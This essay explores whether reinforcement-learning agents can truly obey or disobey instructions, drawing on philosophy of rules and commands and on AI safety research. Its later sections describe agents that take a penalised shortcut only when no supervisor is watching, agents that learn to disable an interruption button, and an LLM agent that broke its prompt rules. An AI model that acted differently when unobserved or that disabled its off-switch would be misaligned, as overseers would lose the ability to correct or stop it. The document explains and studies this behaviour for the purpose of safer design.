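# Can reinforcement-learning agents obey or disobey an instructor?

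## What is being asked when we ask whether a learning agent obeys?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. When people give instructions to machines that learn in this way, or in related ways, researchers often say that the machine "obeyed" or "disobeyed". These words come from human life, and it is not obvious whether they describe the machine itself or only how its behaviour looks from outside.

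Suppose an instructor tells a delivery robot to take route B to a customer's house, and the robot takes route A. Did the robot disobey? It may have understood the instructor and taken route A anyway. It may have misheard, or have "route B" stored under an old label. It may have worked out that the instructor wanted the parcel there by noon and didn't know that roadworks had closed route B. Its radio link may have been dead, or its software may always pick route A and have no means of taking in an instruction. A neighbour watching the robot turn onto route A would see the same thing in every case. Mirsky (2025) similarly points out in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that an agent with no autonomy cannot override a command on purpose, but can misinterpret one and so look rebellious to an onlooker.

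The *instructor* is the person who tells the agent what to do, and an *instruction* is what the instructor tells it. An *order* is an instruction that names one particular action, like "take route B". An agent *conforms* when it does what the instruction says, whether for some reason or by accident, and *departs* from the instruction when it does not. An agent can do either without *obeying* or *disobeying*, which also require at least that it understand the instruction as an instruction. The delivery robot certainly departed from its order, but nobody can yet tell whether it disobeyed.

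### How a learning agent comes to act

In this field, an *agent* is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. The term doesn't imply a will or a mind. The *state* is the situation the agent is in. For the delivery robot, this might be its position, its battery charge and the traffic on both routes. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as turning left. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens. The robot might get ten points for delivering the parcel and lose one for each minute on the road. The agent's *policy*, usually written as π, is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it has observed.

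In *standard reinforcement learning*, somebody supplies the reward, and the agent learns a policy that earns as much of it as possible over time. The agent may therefore accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose the designer of a home heating controller awards it a point for every half-hour in which an occupied room is warm and takes away a point for each unit of gas it burns. At first the controller starts the boiler at more or less random times. Starting at five in the morning burns gas while everyone is asleep, and starting at seven leaves the household cold at breakfast. The controller keeps a running estimate of how many points each starting time earns and tries the poor ones less and less often. After some weeks, it starts the boiler at six on most mornings.

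The basic reinforcement-learning framework contains states, actions and rewards, but no separate element for instructions. A designer who wants an agent to respond to orders therefore has to build them into what the agent observes, what it is rewarded for, or both.

In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), by contrast, the program starts from a person's behaviour and works out which reward that person is pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem as extracting a reward function, the rule that assigns the points, from observed, optimal behaviour. One motive for IRL is that people often cannot write this rule down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it may be hard to specify exactly how a driver should trade off one aim against another, but an expert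 can demonstrate it.

Route planning is another everyday example of this kind of learning, and it is close to the delivery robot example. Few drivers could say how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a bad junction, but their routes give evidence of it. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a system that learns such hidden preferences from people's journeys. The problem involved hundreds of millions of both states and recorded journeys, and the researchers report a 16–24% improvement in route quality at a global scale.

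For example, suppose a woman drives to work by the ring road every morning, although the high street is three minutes quicker. If she is good at getting what she wants, something must make up for the three minutes. She may hate the traffic lights on the high street, or there may be a bakery on the ring road. Her habit alone does not show which, because many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore begin by characterising the whole set of them. Further observations, such as which route she takes on Sundays when the bakery is shut, can narrow the set. IRL changes where the reward comes from but leaves the rest of the method much the same, since the program still has to find a policy that earns a lot of the estimated reward.

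A learning agent can treat what people say, like what they do, as evidence of what they want. A delivery robot that learns this way would treat the instruction "take route B" as evidence of what the instructor wants, and that evidence may lead it to take route A.

### Two uses of one word

The disagreement over "obedience" comes into view with two papers that use the word very differently. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, gave it a mathematical definition. A robot's obedience, in their sense, is the probability that it follows the order:

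O = P(π(h) = o)

Here h is the history of states and orders so far, π(h) is the action the robot's policy picks given that history, and o is the latest order. If the robot's action matches the order about 80% of the time, its obedience is about 0.8. The term *measured obedience* distinguishes this quantity from obeying in the fuller sense.

The definition is useful because anyone who can see the orders and the actions can estimate the quantity, without a theory of what goes on inside the robot. Milli and colleagues also used the definition to prove theorems about how closely a robot that infers its instructor's preferences will follow orders, and about what the instructor gains or loses as a result.

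But the formula does not take into account why the action matches the order. If a robot's policy is to drive route B whatever anyone says, and its instructor happens to order route B every time, its measured obedience is 1, the highest possible. If the instructor starts ordering route A, measured obedience drops to 0, although nothing in the robot has changed. In the model that Milli and colleagues use, the robot observes each order, but the formula does not require its policy to use that observation.

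In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022) warn of a "potentially hazardous conflation" of true disobedience with behaviour that merely fails to conform. They try to separate figurative uses of the word "disobedience" from uses that imply a deeper kind of agency. On their account, an agent truly disobeys an instruction only if it has some understanding of that instruction. The robot that always drives route B does not meet this condition. By the same reasoning, which the paper's title suggests, the robot was not obeying while it scored perfectly either.

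Milli and colleagues may define a technical term as they like, so this does not refute them. In their proofs, "obedience" means only what the formula says. But their prose also draws on the word's ordinary meaning. They call a robot with O below 1 "sometimes disobedient", and write that where the robot has a wrong model of what people want, "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret". The formula measures only whether two variables match, so a reader who takes "rebellion" literally accepts a claim about the robot that neither the definition nor the theorems support. The main question is what a match or mismatch is evidence of. A robot that switches routes whenever the instructor switches orders at least responds to orders, unlike the robot that always drives route B. But a lamp also responds to its switch, so responding to orders is not enough to show obedience.

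The looser use of the word is still common. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from the written instructions of AI agents and checks records of the agents' work against them. In one of the 424 customer service records it was run on, a customer suspects that she has booked several flights by mistake, and the agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancels the correct two reservations. A benchmark that checks only the outcome gives the agent full marks. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, partly because it wrote to the customer and operated the booking system in the same message, which its rules forbade, and partly because it offered the opinion that her itinerary now made more sense.

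These are departures from instructions, and a company that runs such an agent has good reason to want to know about them, but they may not be wilful. Sharma and colleagues use "willful disobedience" for "selectively ignoring or deviating from prompt-specified rules". Comparing an agent's actions with its rules can show that it deviated, but cannot by itself show whether it disregarded a rule or lost track of it. AgentPex also marks the agent down for not re-checking the reservations after cancelling them. It is doubtful that this is even a departure from instructions, because the agent deviated from a plan that AgentPex had generated and the agent never saw.

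Other researchers keep to the narrower use. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) reserve "disobedience" for intentional violations of a norm, a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. They describe a violation as unintentional when the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. They add that telling the two apart requires reasons from the agent, not just detection of the violation.

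### Whether the words apply, and two neighbouring questions

Discussions of machine obedience tend to mix a question about concepts with a question about ethics and design and a question of fact.

The factual question is whether agents follow their instructions. Researchers answer it by counting, as Sharma and colleagues do with their records and as anyone could with measurements of obedience. They can count accurately without deciding whether any of the cases they count should be called disobedience.

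Milli and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether agents *should* follow their instructions, and their answer is roughly "not always, but err on that side for now". They write that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”* gives a more vivid example of why a robot should not simply conform. A distracted owner wants oil on the salad and tells a household robot to pour, without noticing that the robot is still in the kitchen. The robot does exactly what the order says, pouring the oil onto a hot stovetop and starting a fire. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a machine which always does what people ask is of limited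 use and possibly unsafe, and calls for machines that can refuse and give their reasons.

The remaining question, and the subject here, is whether "obey" and "disobey" apply to learning agents at all. It is partly independent of the other two. One can hold that the kitchen robot ought to have stopped, and build it to stop, without deciding whether stopping would have been disobedience or just a well-placed safety check.

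This independence has limits, though, because recommending that agents sometimes disobey assumes that they can. Mirsky argues that artificial teammates should be capable of "intelligent disobedience", like guide dogs, which refuse a command to walk into traffic. In one example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn its handler requests, but it recognises that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot safely manage, so it proposes a different way. Such a robot must understand both what the handler asked for and what the handler was trying to achieve, and Mirsky cites Arnold and colleagues for the point that disobedience presupposes understanding.

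### What depends on the answer

Suppose the parcel arrives late and the delivery company wants to know why. If the robot misheard the order, the engineers should look at its speech recognition. Extra training that rewards it for following orders would be wasted, since it was already following the order as it heard it. If the robot understood the order but drove route A because its model of what the instructor cared about was wrong, the engineers should repair that model. And if the robot was right about the roadworks, the parcel might have been even later on route B, and the instructor's map may need correcting. All three cases could be reported as "the robot disobeyed", so the engineers couldn't tell from that report what to fix.

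Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues draw the same distinction for whole multi-agent systems. They argue that unintentional violations are a sign that agents cannot tell which rules are in force or to whom they apply, and that the remedy is to make this clearer. The reasons behind intentional violations can instead point to faults in the rules or in how the institution manages them.

Responsibility is harder, because "disobeyed" can suggest that the fault lies with the machine rather than with the people who built it, trained it or gave it the order. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues propose that if a machine objects that a task breaks a norm and the user forces it to go ahead, the user must understand that the violation will occur and accept liability for it. This works only if the machine has registered the request and stated its objection. A robot with a dead radio link can't do either, so the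 user doesn't take on liability under this proposal.

A machine may not be to blame even when it seems to announce its own disobedience. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues retell a story that the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published in 1990, about a household robot named Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees to bring one. Twenty minutes later, Willie still hasn't brought the beer and explains that it had intended to but decided to do something else. The owner sends Willie back to the manufacturer with a complaint about the robot's lack of commitment.

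## What does an agent need in order to obey or disobey?

On a freezing morning, the manager of a builders' yard leaves a note for one of the workers: "Grit the yard before eight." By eight o'clock, the worker has gritted the yard. Most people would say that she obeyed, but this is only right if four things are true:

1. Her behaviour matches the instruction.
2. The instruction caused her behaviour.
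3. She represents the instruction as an instruction, meaning as something that another person has told her to do.
4. Her reason for doing it is that the manager told her to.

These conditions get steadily harder to meet, and a manager looking out at a gritted yard can check only the first of them.

### Matching an instruction and being moved by it

Suppose the wind carried off the note before the worker arrived, but she saw the ice, thought somebody would break a leg, and fetched the grit. She did exactly what the note instructed, but not because of the instruction. Her action would still count towards her obedience as Milli and colleagues measure it.

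Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues reserve "disobedience" for intentional violations, but they define obeying a norm as merely acting in accordance with it. The monitoring system they design labels an event "Obedient" if it finds no breach, and examines reasons only if it finds one. This makes sense for an institution, which has little cause to question people who kept to the rules, but it also means that the worker who never saw the note counts as obedient.

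A thermostat meets one more condition than she does, because its setting causes its behaviour. In older models, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a circuit and starts the boiler, and the dial sets how far the strip has to bend. If the owner turns the dial up to 20 degrees, the boiler starts, and if the owner turns it down to 15, the boiler stays off. But the thermostat responds in the same way if a cat moves the dial. Its parts register a temperature, and nothing in it represents a person or what a person has asked for.

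People sometimes respond to instructions like this too. If the manager shouts "Drop it!" and the noise startles the worker into dropping the bag, his shout has caused the behaviour he called for, but she would also have dropped the bag if he had shouted "Hold on!"

An instruction can cause the worker to do something she would have done without it. Suppose she reads the note and grits the yard because of it, but would otherwise have noticed the ice five minutes later and gritted the yard anyway. She may still have obeyed. Changing the instruction is more revealing than removing it. If the manager had written "Leave the yard, a contractor is coming", would she have left it? If so, she tends to act on instructions, although this doesn't prove that she acted on the note that morning.

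### Recognising an instruction

Suppose an instructor tells two delivery robots to take route B. In the first robot, the message writes "B" into the memory slot that steers the wheels. The second robot stores a record like "the instructor told me to take route B" and consults it when choosing a route. The two robots usually behave the same way. But if roadworks close route B and both switch to route A, the first robot overwrites the "B", which was its only trace of the order. The second still has its record, so it can report that it departed from the order or ask the instructor what to do next.

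The second robot can represent the instruction separately from its own action, and an agent needs at least this ability to disobey. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues similarly say that a machine that deliberately refuses commands must be able to be "aware" that someone is asking it to do something, instead of reacting directly to input. The quotation marks are theirs, and the requirement doesn't seem to involve consciousness. An agent has to keep track of who told whom to do what, and this record has to affect what it does.

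A trained dog is a harder case than either robot. Its owner says "sit" and gives it a biscuit when it sits. If the dog also sits whenever an actor on television says "sit", it is probably responding to a sound. If it looks round to see who is speaking and ignores the word when two people use it in conversation, it is picking up something about who is addressing whom. Dogs may well differ, and the same dog may do better with some commands than others. The condition need not have a yes-or-no answer for every animal or machine.

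Guide dogs look like the best candidates, because they refuse the command to go forward when a car is coming. Mirsky writes that this refusal is a safety mechanism that comes from specific training, not a sign of defiance. That training could in principle work without the dog understanding the command. A trainer could reward the dog for walking when it hears "forward" on a clear road, and for standing still when it hears "forward" and sees a car. The dog would then have learned two responses to two combinations of signals, and its refusal would be no better evidence of understanding than its walking. If the dog waited for the car to pass and then crossed without a new command, that would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that the dog had remembered the instruction while not acting on it. A patient trainer could perhaps teach that behavior too.

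To understand an instruction, an agent has to know what would count as carrying it out, not just keep a record of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the classic discussion of this problem. In it, a pupil who has been learning to add two writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004 and 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. His answers up to 1000 fit both the rule "add two" and the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that".

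In section 201, Wittgenstein presents the difficulty as a paradox. If any action can be interpreted as according with a rule, it can also be interpreted as conflicting with it, and then accord and conflict lose their meaning. Storing an interpretation next to the rule doesn't help, because the words of the interpretation need interpreting too. Wittgenstein still holds that people follow rules. He concludes that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show this grasp in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in each case. He adds in section 202 that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it.

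So neither the stored sentence nor the delivery robot's own report that it is following orders can show that it understands them. Better evidence would be that it handles new cases the way its instructor would. For example, it would count a diversion signposted as part of route B as route B, but not a parallel street.

Wittgenstein also gives a reason not to require too much of an agent. In section 206 he compares following a rule to obeying an order, and remarks that we are trained to do this and react to an order in a particular way. A soldier on parade turns left at the sergeant's shout without thinking, and he surely obeys. Unlike the startled worker, he could say afterwards what the order was, would notice if he had turned the wrong way, and wouldn't turn if the same shout came from a film. So training does not rule out understanding, and an agent can recognise instructions without thinking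 about each one.

### The printer that refuses to print

In *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, Arnold and colleagues distinguish true disobedience from figurative talk, such as saying that a printer "refuses" to print or that a car "won't listen". On their account, an agent truly disobeys through an action that presupposes some understanding of the instruction it violates.

The jammed printer fails every part of this description. Cases that fail only one part show why each is needed. If a porter understands that he should bring the crate inside, but slips on the ice and drops it, he has departed from the instruction. He has not disobeyed it, because slipping is not an action of his. A new porter who speaks no English might carry the crate to the van because crates usually go there. He has acted, but he has not disobeyed either, because he did not understand the instruction.

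The paper's title makes a stronger claim, which one could defend as follows. A jammed printer can fail to follow an instruction, but it doesn't disobey, because it understands nothing. So the difference between failing to follow an instruction and disobeying it must lie in what the agent understands. An agent that understands an instruction well enough to knowingly go against it also understands it well enough to knowingly carry it out, so anything that can disobey can also obey.

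Obeying and disobeying both require an agent to recognise the instruction, but only obeying requires the agent to treat it as a reason for acting. Suppose a manager leaves a note telling staff to stay at their desks. A worker who reads it, knows it applies to her, and goes for a coffee has disobeyed. She may have a coffee at that time every day, so the note need not have caused anything she did, and it was not her reason for going. She disobeyed because she recognised the instruction and acted against it.

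Suppose a being understands exactly what orders are, but no order could ever move it. It would depart from orders knowingly, so it would meet the condition that true disobedience requires some understanding of the instruction. But it couldn't obey, so if the title is right, it couldn't disobey either. The word "disobedience" does seem slightly off for this being, which has never been under anyone's orders. It seems more like a bystander who hears a drill sergeant shouting and walks on. Still, I doubt that ordinary usage settles whether such a being can disobey, and the answer doesn't affect the case of the printer.

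The phrase "some understanding" also leaves open how much an agent needs. In an invited talk at a 2023 workshop of AAMAS, a yearly conference on autonomous agents, Scheutz argued that people need robots with at least a rudimentary understanding of our normative expectations, which the robots can use to decide whether to reject an instruction. He added that nobody needs or wants rebel robots. A rudimentary understanding is a low requirement, but a printer still falls well short of it.

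### Being told as a reason

Suppose the note didn't blow away. The worker reads it, sees that it is an order from the manager to her, and realises that the temperature must have dropped overnight. She grits the yard so that nobody slips. The note caused her to act, and she recognised it as an instruction. But her reason for acting was the ice, so a weather forecast would have had the same effect.

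The worker has treated an order as advice. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), complains that people confuse commands with counsel because speakers use the same words, "do this", for both. Someone giving a command expects the hearer to need no reason other than the speaker's will, while someone giving counsel argues from the benefit to the hearer. In one of Hobbes's biblical examples, Jesus tells his disciples to fetch an ass from a village, which is a command because their reason for going is their master's will. "Sell all thou hast" is counsel because the reason for doing it is the treasure in heaven that the hearer will gain.

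Hobbes also holds that a command aims at the speaker's own benefit, but this second test sometimes conflicts with the first. A father who tells his daughter to put on a coat, without giving a reason, has her benefit in mind but expects her to do it because he said so. The first test is the one that matters for obeying, and it is easier to apply to machines, since it is unclear whether anything benefits a robot.

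The confusion Hobbes describes has reappeared in the written instructions that companies give to AI agents. Sharma and colleagues discuss an agent that must use a calculator tool but correctly does a simple sum itself. They suggest that the agent may implicitly be treating the tool as unnecessary, and ask how designers should separate commands an agent must obey from advisory instructions. If "use the calculator" is advice about how to get sums right, the agent has lost nothing by ignoring it, but if it is a command, getting the right answer doesn't excuse the agent for disobeying.

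The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the kind of reason a command is meant to provide *content-independent*, meaning that the hearer is to treat the fact that the speaker gave the command as a reason, whatever the speaker tells her to do. According to the legal theorist Noam Gur, the idea has become part of the standard vocabulary of legal theory since Hart introduced it and Joseph Raz took it up, although theorists still disagree sharply about it.

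For example, the manager might tell the worker to stack some pallets against the left wall, and mention that he chose the wall by tossing a coin. His order gives her no information about which wall is better. If she treats his orders purely as advice about the yard, she has no more reason to use the left wall than the right, but if she obeys, she uses the left wall.

Hart's best-known example suggests that someone can obey an order without having a duty to obey it. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), a gunman orders his victim to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. Hart agrees that the victim, if he obeyed, was "obliged" to hand it over, but thinks it would be a mistake to say that he "had an obligation" to do so. Hart is arguing against a theory that explains legal duty in terms of orders backed by threats,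 because he thinks the threat does not create a duty.

The victim does obey, however. He hands over his money because the gunman told him to, even though the demand matters to him only because of the gun. If the gunman had asked for his watch instead, he would have handed that over. The worker who thinks only of the ice is different, because the manager's note just drew her attention to ice that was already there, whereas the victim had no reason to part with his money until the gunman demanded it. So an agent can obey out of fear, and presumably for pay, without thinking that the person giving the orders has any right to give them.

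Hart thought that commanders usually want more than this. In a later essay, published in Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart 1997), he argues that Jeremy Bentham's account of law in terms of commands and habits of obedience distorts important features of law. He adds that a command is *peremptory*, meaning that the commander intends the hearer to act on the commander's will instead of deliberating for herself about whether the act is a good idea.

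Raz developed this into a theory of *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he describes Jeremy, a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him weighty arguments against it. Jeremy admits that the friend may have a case, but says that it isn't for him to act on it, because orders are orders. He can think about the arguments as much as he likes, but not act on them. Moreso explains in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (2024) that, for Raz, legal norms give people both a reason to do what the norm prescribes and an exclusionary reason not to act on reasons against it. Heuer notes in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) that Raz thinks such reasons are also common outside the law.

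This differs from giving an order a lot of weight. Suppose the order counts for 10 and the friend's arguments for 4. Jeremy would take the van, and so would a soldier who simply weighs all the reasons. If the friend's arguments counted for 12, that soldier would leave the van, but Jeremy would still take it, as long as the order excludes those arguments.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs the second kind of reasoning. In *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, Himma (2024) argues that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons to meet the objective norms of practical reasoning. An account of obeying does not have to resolve this. If the weighing soldier takes the van because the order tipped the balance, it would be odd to deny that he obeyed. He has to treat the order as a reason because it is an order, but it doesn't have to exclude his other reasons.

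Raz's distinction between conforming to a reason and complying with it fits the worker better. A person *conforms* to a reason if she does what it favours, and *complies* with it if she does so for that reason. The worker who grits the yard because of the ice conforms to the manager's order without complying with it. In *Reason, Reasons & Normativity*, Raz observes that hunger is a reason to eat, and suggests that even animals without the faculty of reason eat when they are hungry. Likewise, a dog may sit when there is good reason for it to sit, without taking anything as a reason.

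### Obedience as a way of predicting behaviour

Daniel Dennett would doubt that we need to look for a further fact behind the dog's behaviour. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes how we can predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and assuming it will act accordingly. If this strategy predicts the system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, then the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. This suggests that an agent obeys an instruction if treating it as obeying predicts its behaviour well.

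This view is less permissive than it may sound. Treating a jammed printer as disobedient predicts that threats or an apology might help, and they don't. Dennett is willing to ascribe very simple beliefs to a thermostat, but "it obeys its owner" predicts nothing about a thermostat that its wiring diagram doesn't predict just as well. Nor does the view make a single gritted yard into obedience, since a prediction covers what the worker would do in other circumstances too. Many of the differences between the cases above show up in such predictions:

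| What one wants to know | What to change | What to expect if she obeys |
|---|---|---|
| Does the note affect what she does? | The note tells her to leave the yard alone | She leaves it alone |
| Does she recognise it as an instruction to her? | The note is addressed to a colleague | She leaves the job to the colleague |
| Is the manager's order her reason? | She learns that the ice has melted, but the order stands | She grits anyway, or asks the manager whether she still should |

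In the last case, the worker who cared only about the ice would put the grit back in the bin. So an observer who takes the intentional stance can distinguish even an agent that acts on an order from one that uses it as information, provided that the observer thinks of the right test and the agent's other aims don't affect the result. A worker may grit a dry yard to please the manager, for example, and it would take more tests to find this out.

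Dennett's view also answers the common objection that no machine can be called obedient because its engineers can explain everything it does from its code. He imagines Martians intelligent enough to predict human behaviour from physics alone, without attributing beliefs to people. He argues that the Martians would miss a real pattern in that behaviour. If people can obey even though their behaviour is predictable from physics, then explaining a robot's behaviour from its code doesn't by itself show that the robot never obeys.

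The view is weakest where two very different mechanisms would behave alike in every test. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast stored list of sensible conversations. A worker robot built the same way would have a stored response to every order in every situation it could meet. It would pass all three tests in the table because its builders had anticipated them. On Dennett's view, it would be hard to deny that the robot obeys. Block would say that it has no intelligence of its own. For him, it matters how the robot arrives at its response, and an observer can find that out only by looking inside.

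## Does an agent trained on rewards obey the person who sets them?

The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent know some of what is inside it, because they decide what it observes, what earns it reward and who can override its actions. An instruction can reach the agent through its observations, its rewards or an override, and the agent learns something different about the instruction in each case.

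A hypothetical robot polishes a supermarket's floors at night and earns 3 points for each aisle it finishes. A supervisor sometimes tells the robot to stop.

### The order as something to observe

The designers could add the order to the state the robot observes, alongside its position and battery charge, as an entry that is 1 if the supervisor has said "stop" and 0 if not. The robot's policy could then depend on the order. But if the designers change nothing else, the robot earns 3 points for finishing an aisle whether or not the supervisor has said "stop", so it learns to carry on in both cases.

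The entry starts to affect what the robot does once it predicts reward. Suppose the supervisor mostly says "stop" when there is broken glass in the aisle, and running over glass costs the robot 10 points. After running over glass enough times, the robot learns to stop when it gets the order. It would also learn to stop at a crunching noise if the noise predicted glass equally well. If its camera shows a clean aisle, the order may make no difference. The robot uses the order as evidence about the floor, much as the worker in the builders' yard used the manager's note as a reminder of the ice.

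### The order as a price

If the designers want the robot to stop even when the floor is clean, they can add a penalty for ignoring the order to the reward. For example, finishing the aisle after a stop order might still gain the robot 3 points, but it loses 5 if the supervisor notices. Stopping earns nothing. If the supervisor notices half the time, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points, which is less than the 3 points gained, so the robot carries on. If he notices 70% of the time, the expected penalty is 3.5 points and the robot stops. The break-even point is 60%.

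The robot doesn't need to know these probabilities, because it keeps a running estimate of the average points it gets for carrying on. If the supervisor notices half the time, half of its attempts earn 3 points and half earn −2, so the estimate settles near 0.5. If he notices 70% of the time, the estimate settles near −0.5, which is worse than the 0 it gets for stopping. The supervisor gives the same order in both cases, and the only difference is how often he notices.

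An agent trained on rewards learns to follow an order only when breaking it would lower the reward it can expect. A courier firm does the same with no-parking signs if it treats fines as a running cost and parks legally only where wardens are likely to fine it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test world in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point for every step. The short route crosses a tile where the agent loses another 30 points if a supervisor is present. The supervisor's presence is set at random at the start of each run, and the agent can observe it. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the long route earns 41 points in total, while the short route earns 47 without a supervisor and 17 with one. An agent that maximises its reward therefore takes the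 short route only when the supervisor is absent.

Leike and colleagues want the agent to take the long route every time, and compare the problem to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They trained two agents on this and other problems. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but where that reward left out something the designers wanted, they did badly by the designers' hidden measure. The researchers suggest random inspection as one remedy. An agent that could not tell whether the supervisor was present would always take the long route, because the short one would average 32 points, less than the long one.

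A penalty does not rule out obedience, since the victim of Hart's gunman also obeys to avoid one. But the victim understands that somebody is telling him to do something, and the polishing robot can stop without understanding this. Suppose the designers replace the stop order with a patch of loose tiles, which the robot can see and which damages its brushes 70% of the time, and the robot loses 5 points each time. It learns the same estimates and stops at the tiles just as it stopped at the order, yet nobody would say that it obeys the tiles.

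### Overriding the agent's action

The supervisor could also have a red button that halts the motors whatever action the robot's policy picks. The button makes the robot conform for the moment, but a robot that is still learning may learn from being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. These interruptions reduce what the robot earns by going outside, so it has an incentive to stay indoors and sort boxes, which its designers did not want.

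An agent may also learn to disable the mechanism for stopping it. In another of the worlds Leike and colleagues built, the agent's direct path crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the run ends after 100 steps. A short detour lets it press a button that switches the tile off. The direct path earns 42 points if the agent isn't interrupted, and the detour earns 38. But a frozen agent ends up with about −100, so the direct path averages about −29. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the detour and presses the button.

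Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, instead of as something that happens in its surroundings:

INT(π)(a | h) = θ·I(h)·π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ·I(h))·π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's own policy, and π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, such as "stand still". I(h) is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent should be interrupted after history h, and θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. θ starts below 1 because if people always stopped the agent at the same point, it would never learn what lies beyond it. θ then rises towards 1 over time. The agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions.

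Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Many agents keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows if they take action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target, and two standard algorithms use different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taking the highest value over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

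In both, r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the warehouse robot goes outside, then it starts to rain and someone overrides the robot's next action. Q-learning estimates the value of going outside from the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even though the robot didn't get to do it. The interruption doesn't affect this estimate, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible, as long as the robot still tries every action often enough. Sarsa uses the action the robot was forced to take, so its estimate of the value of going outside falls.

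Orseau and Armstrong prove the point about Sarsa with an even simpler case. An agent can receive a reward of 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step in a place where somebody may. With γ = 0.5, the discounted totals are 1.8 and 2 if no interruptions occur. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the second place is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa learns to avoid it. A modified algorithm, Safe-Sarsa, fixes this with a small change. It calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, regardless of what the agent was forced to do.

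### Why indifference to a button is not obedience

Whether a robot leaves its off-switch alone can depend on the algorithm used to train it, so leaving the switch alone doesn't show that the robot is deferential. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained agents with four algorithms in the world with the freezing tile. The agents trained with Q-learning left the button alone, as did those trained with a version of Sarsa that uses the same trick as Safe-Sarsa. The agents trained with ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the interruptions, and so did those trained with an evolution strategy, a method that tries out whole policies and favours those that score well.

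Langlois and Everitt then put the same algorithms in a world with a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random, so it struggles to reach its goal. The two algorithms that had left the off-switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. Both results depend on whether an algorithm takes account of changes to its actions, since a supervisor's override and the whisky both change them.

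So the Q-learning agent leaves the switch alone for the same reason that it drinks. To obey a request, an agent must take it into account, whereas safe interruptibility works by keeping the request out of what the agent learns. When the supervisor presses the button, his request causes the robot to behave as he asked, but it bypasses the robot's policy. Similarly, when a driving instructor stops the car with the dual-control brake, the learner has not obeyed the instructor.

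Orseau and Armstrong count the interruption mechanism as part of the agent. In that sense the machine as a whole responds to the request, but only mechanically, as a thermostat responds to its dial.

The difference would show in practice if the robot knew an interruption was coming. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how to handle a robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night. They would want it to prepare for the interruption to minimize the damage to its current tasks. A worker who knew the power went off at 2 a.m. would put down a heavy box before then, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to.

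### Obedience as a causal test

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define obedience without mentioning how the agent learned. In their model, H is the user's request and S records whether the system has shut down, with 0 standing for "shut down" in both. A policy π is obedient if

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The term do(H = 0) means setting the request to "shut down", whatever the user would have said, and letting everything else run as usual. The policy is obedient if the system is then certain to shut down.

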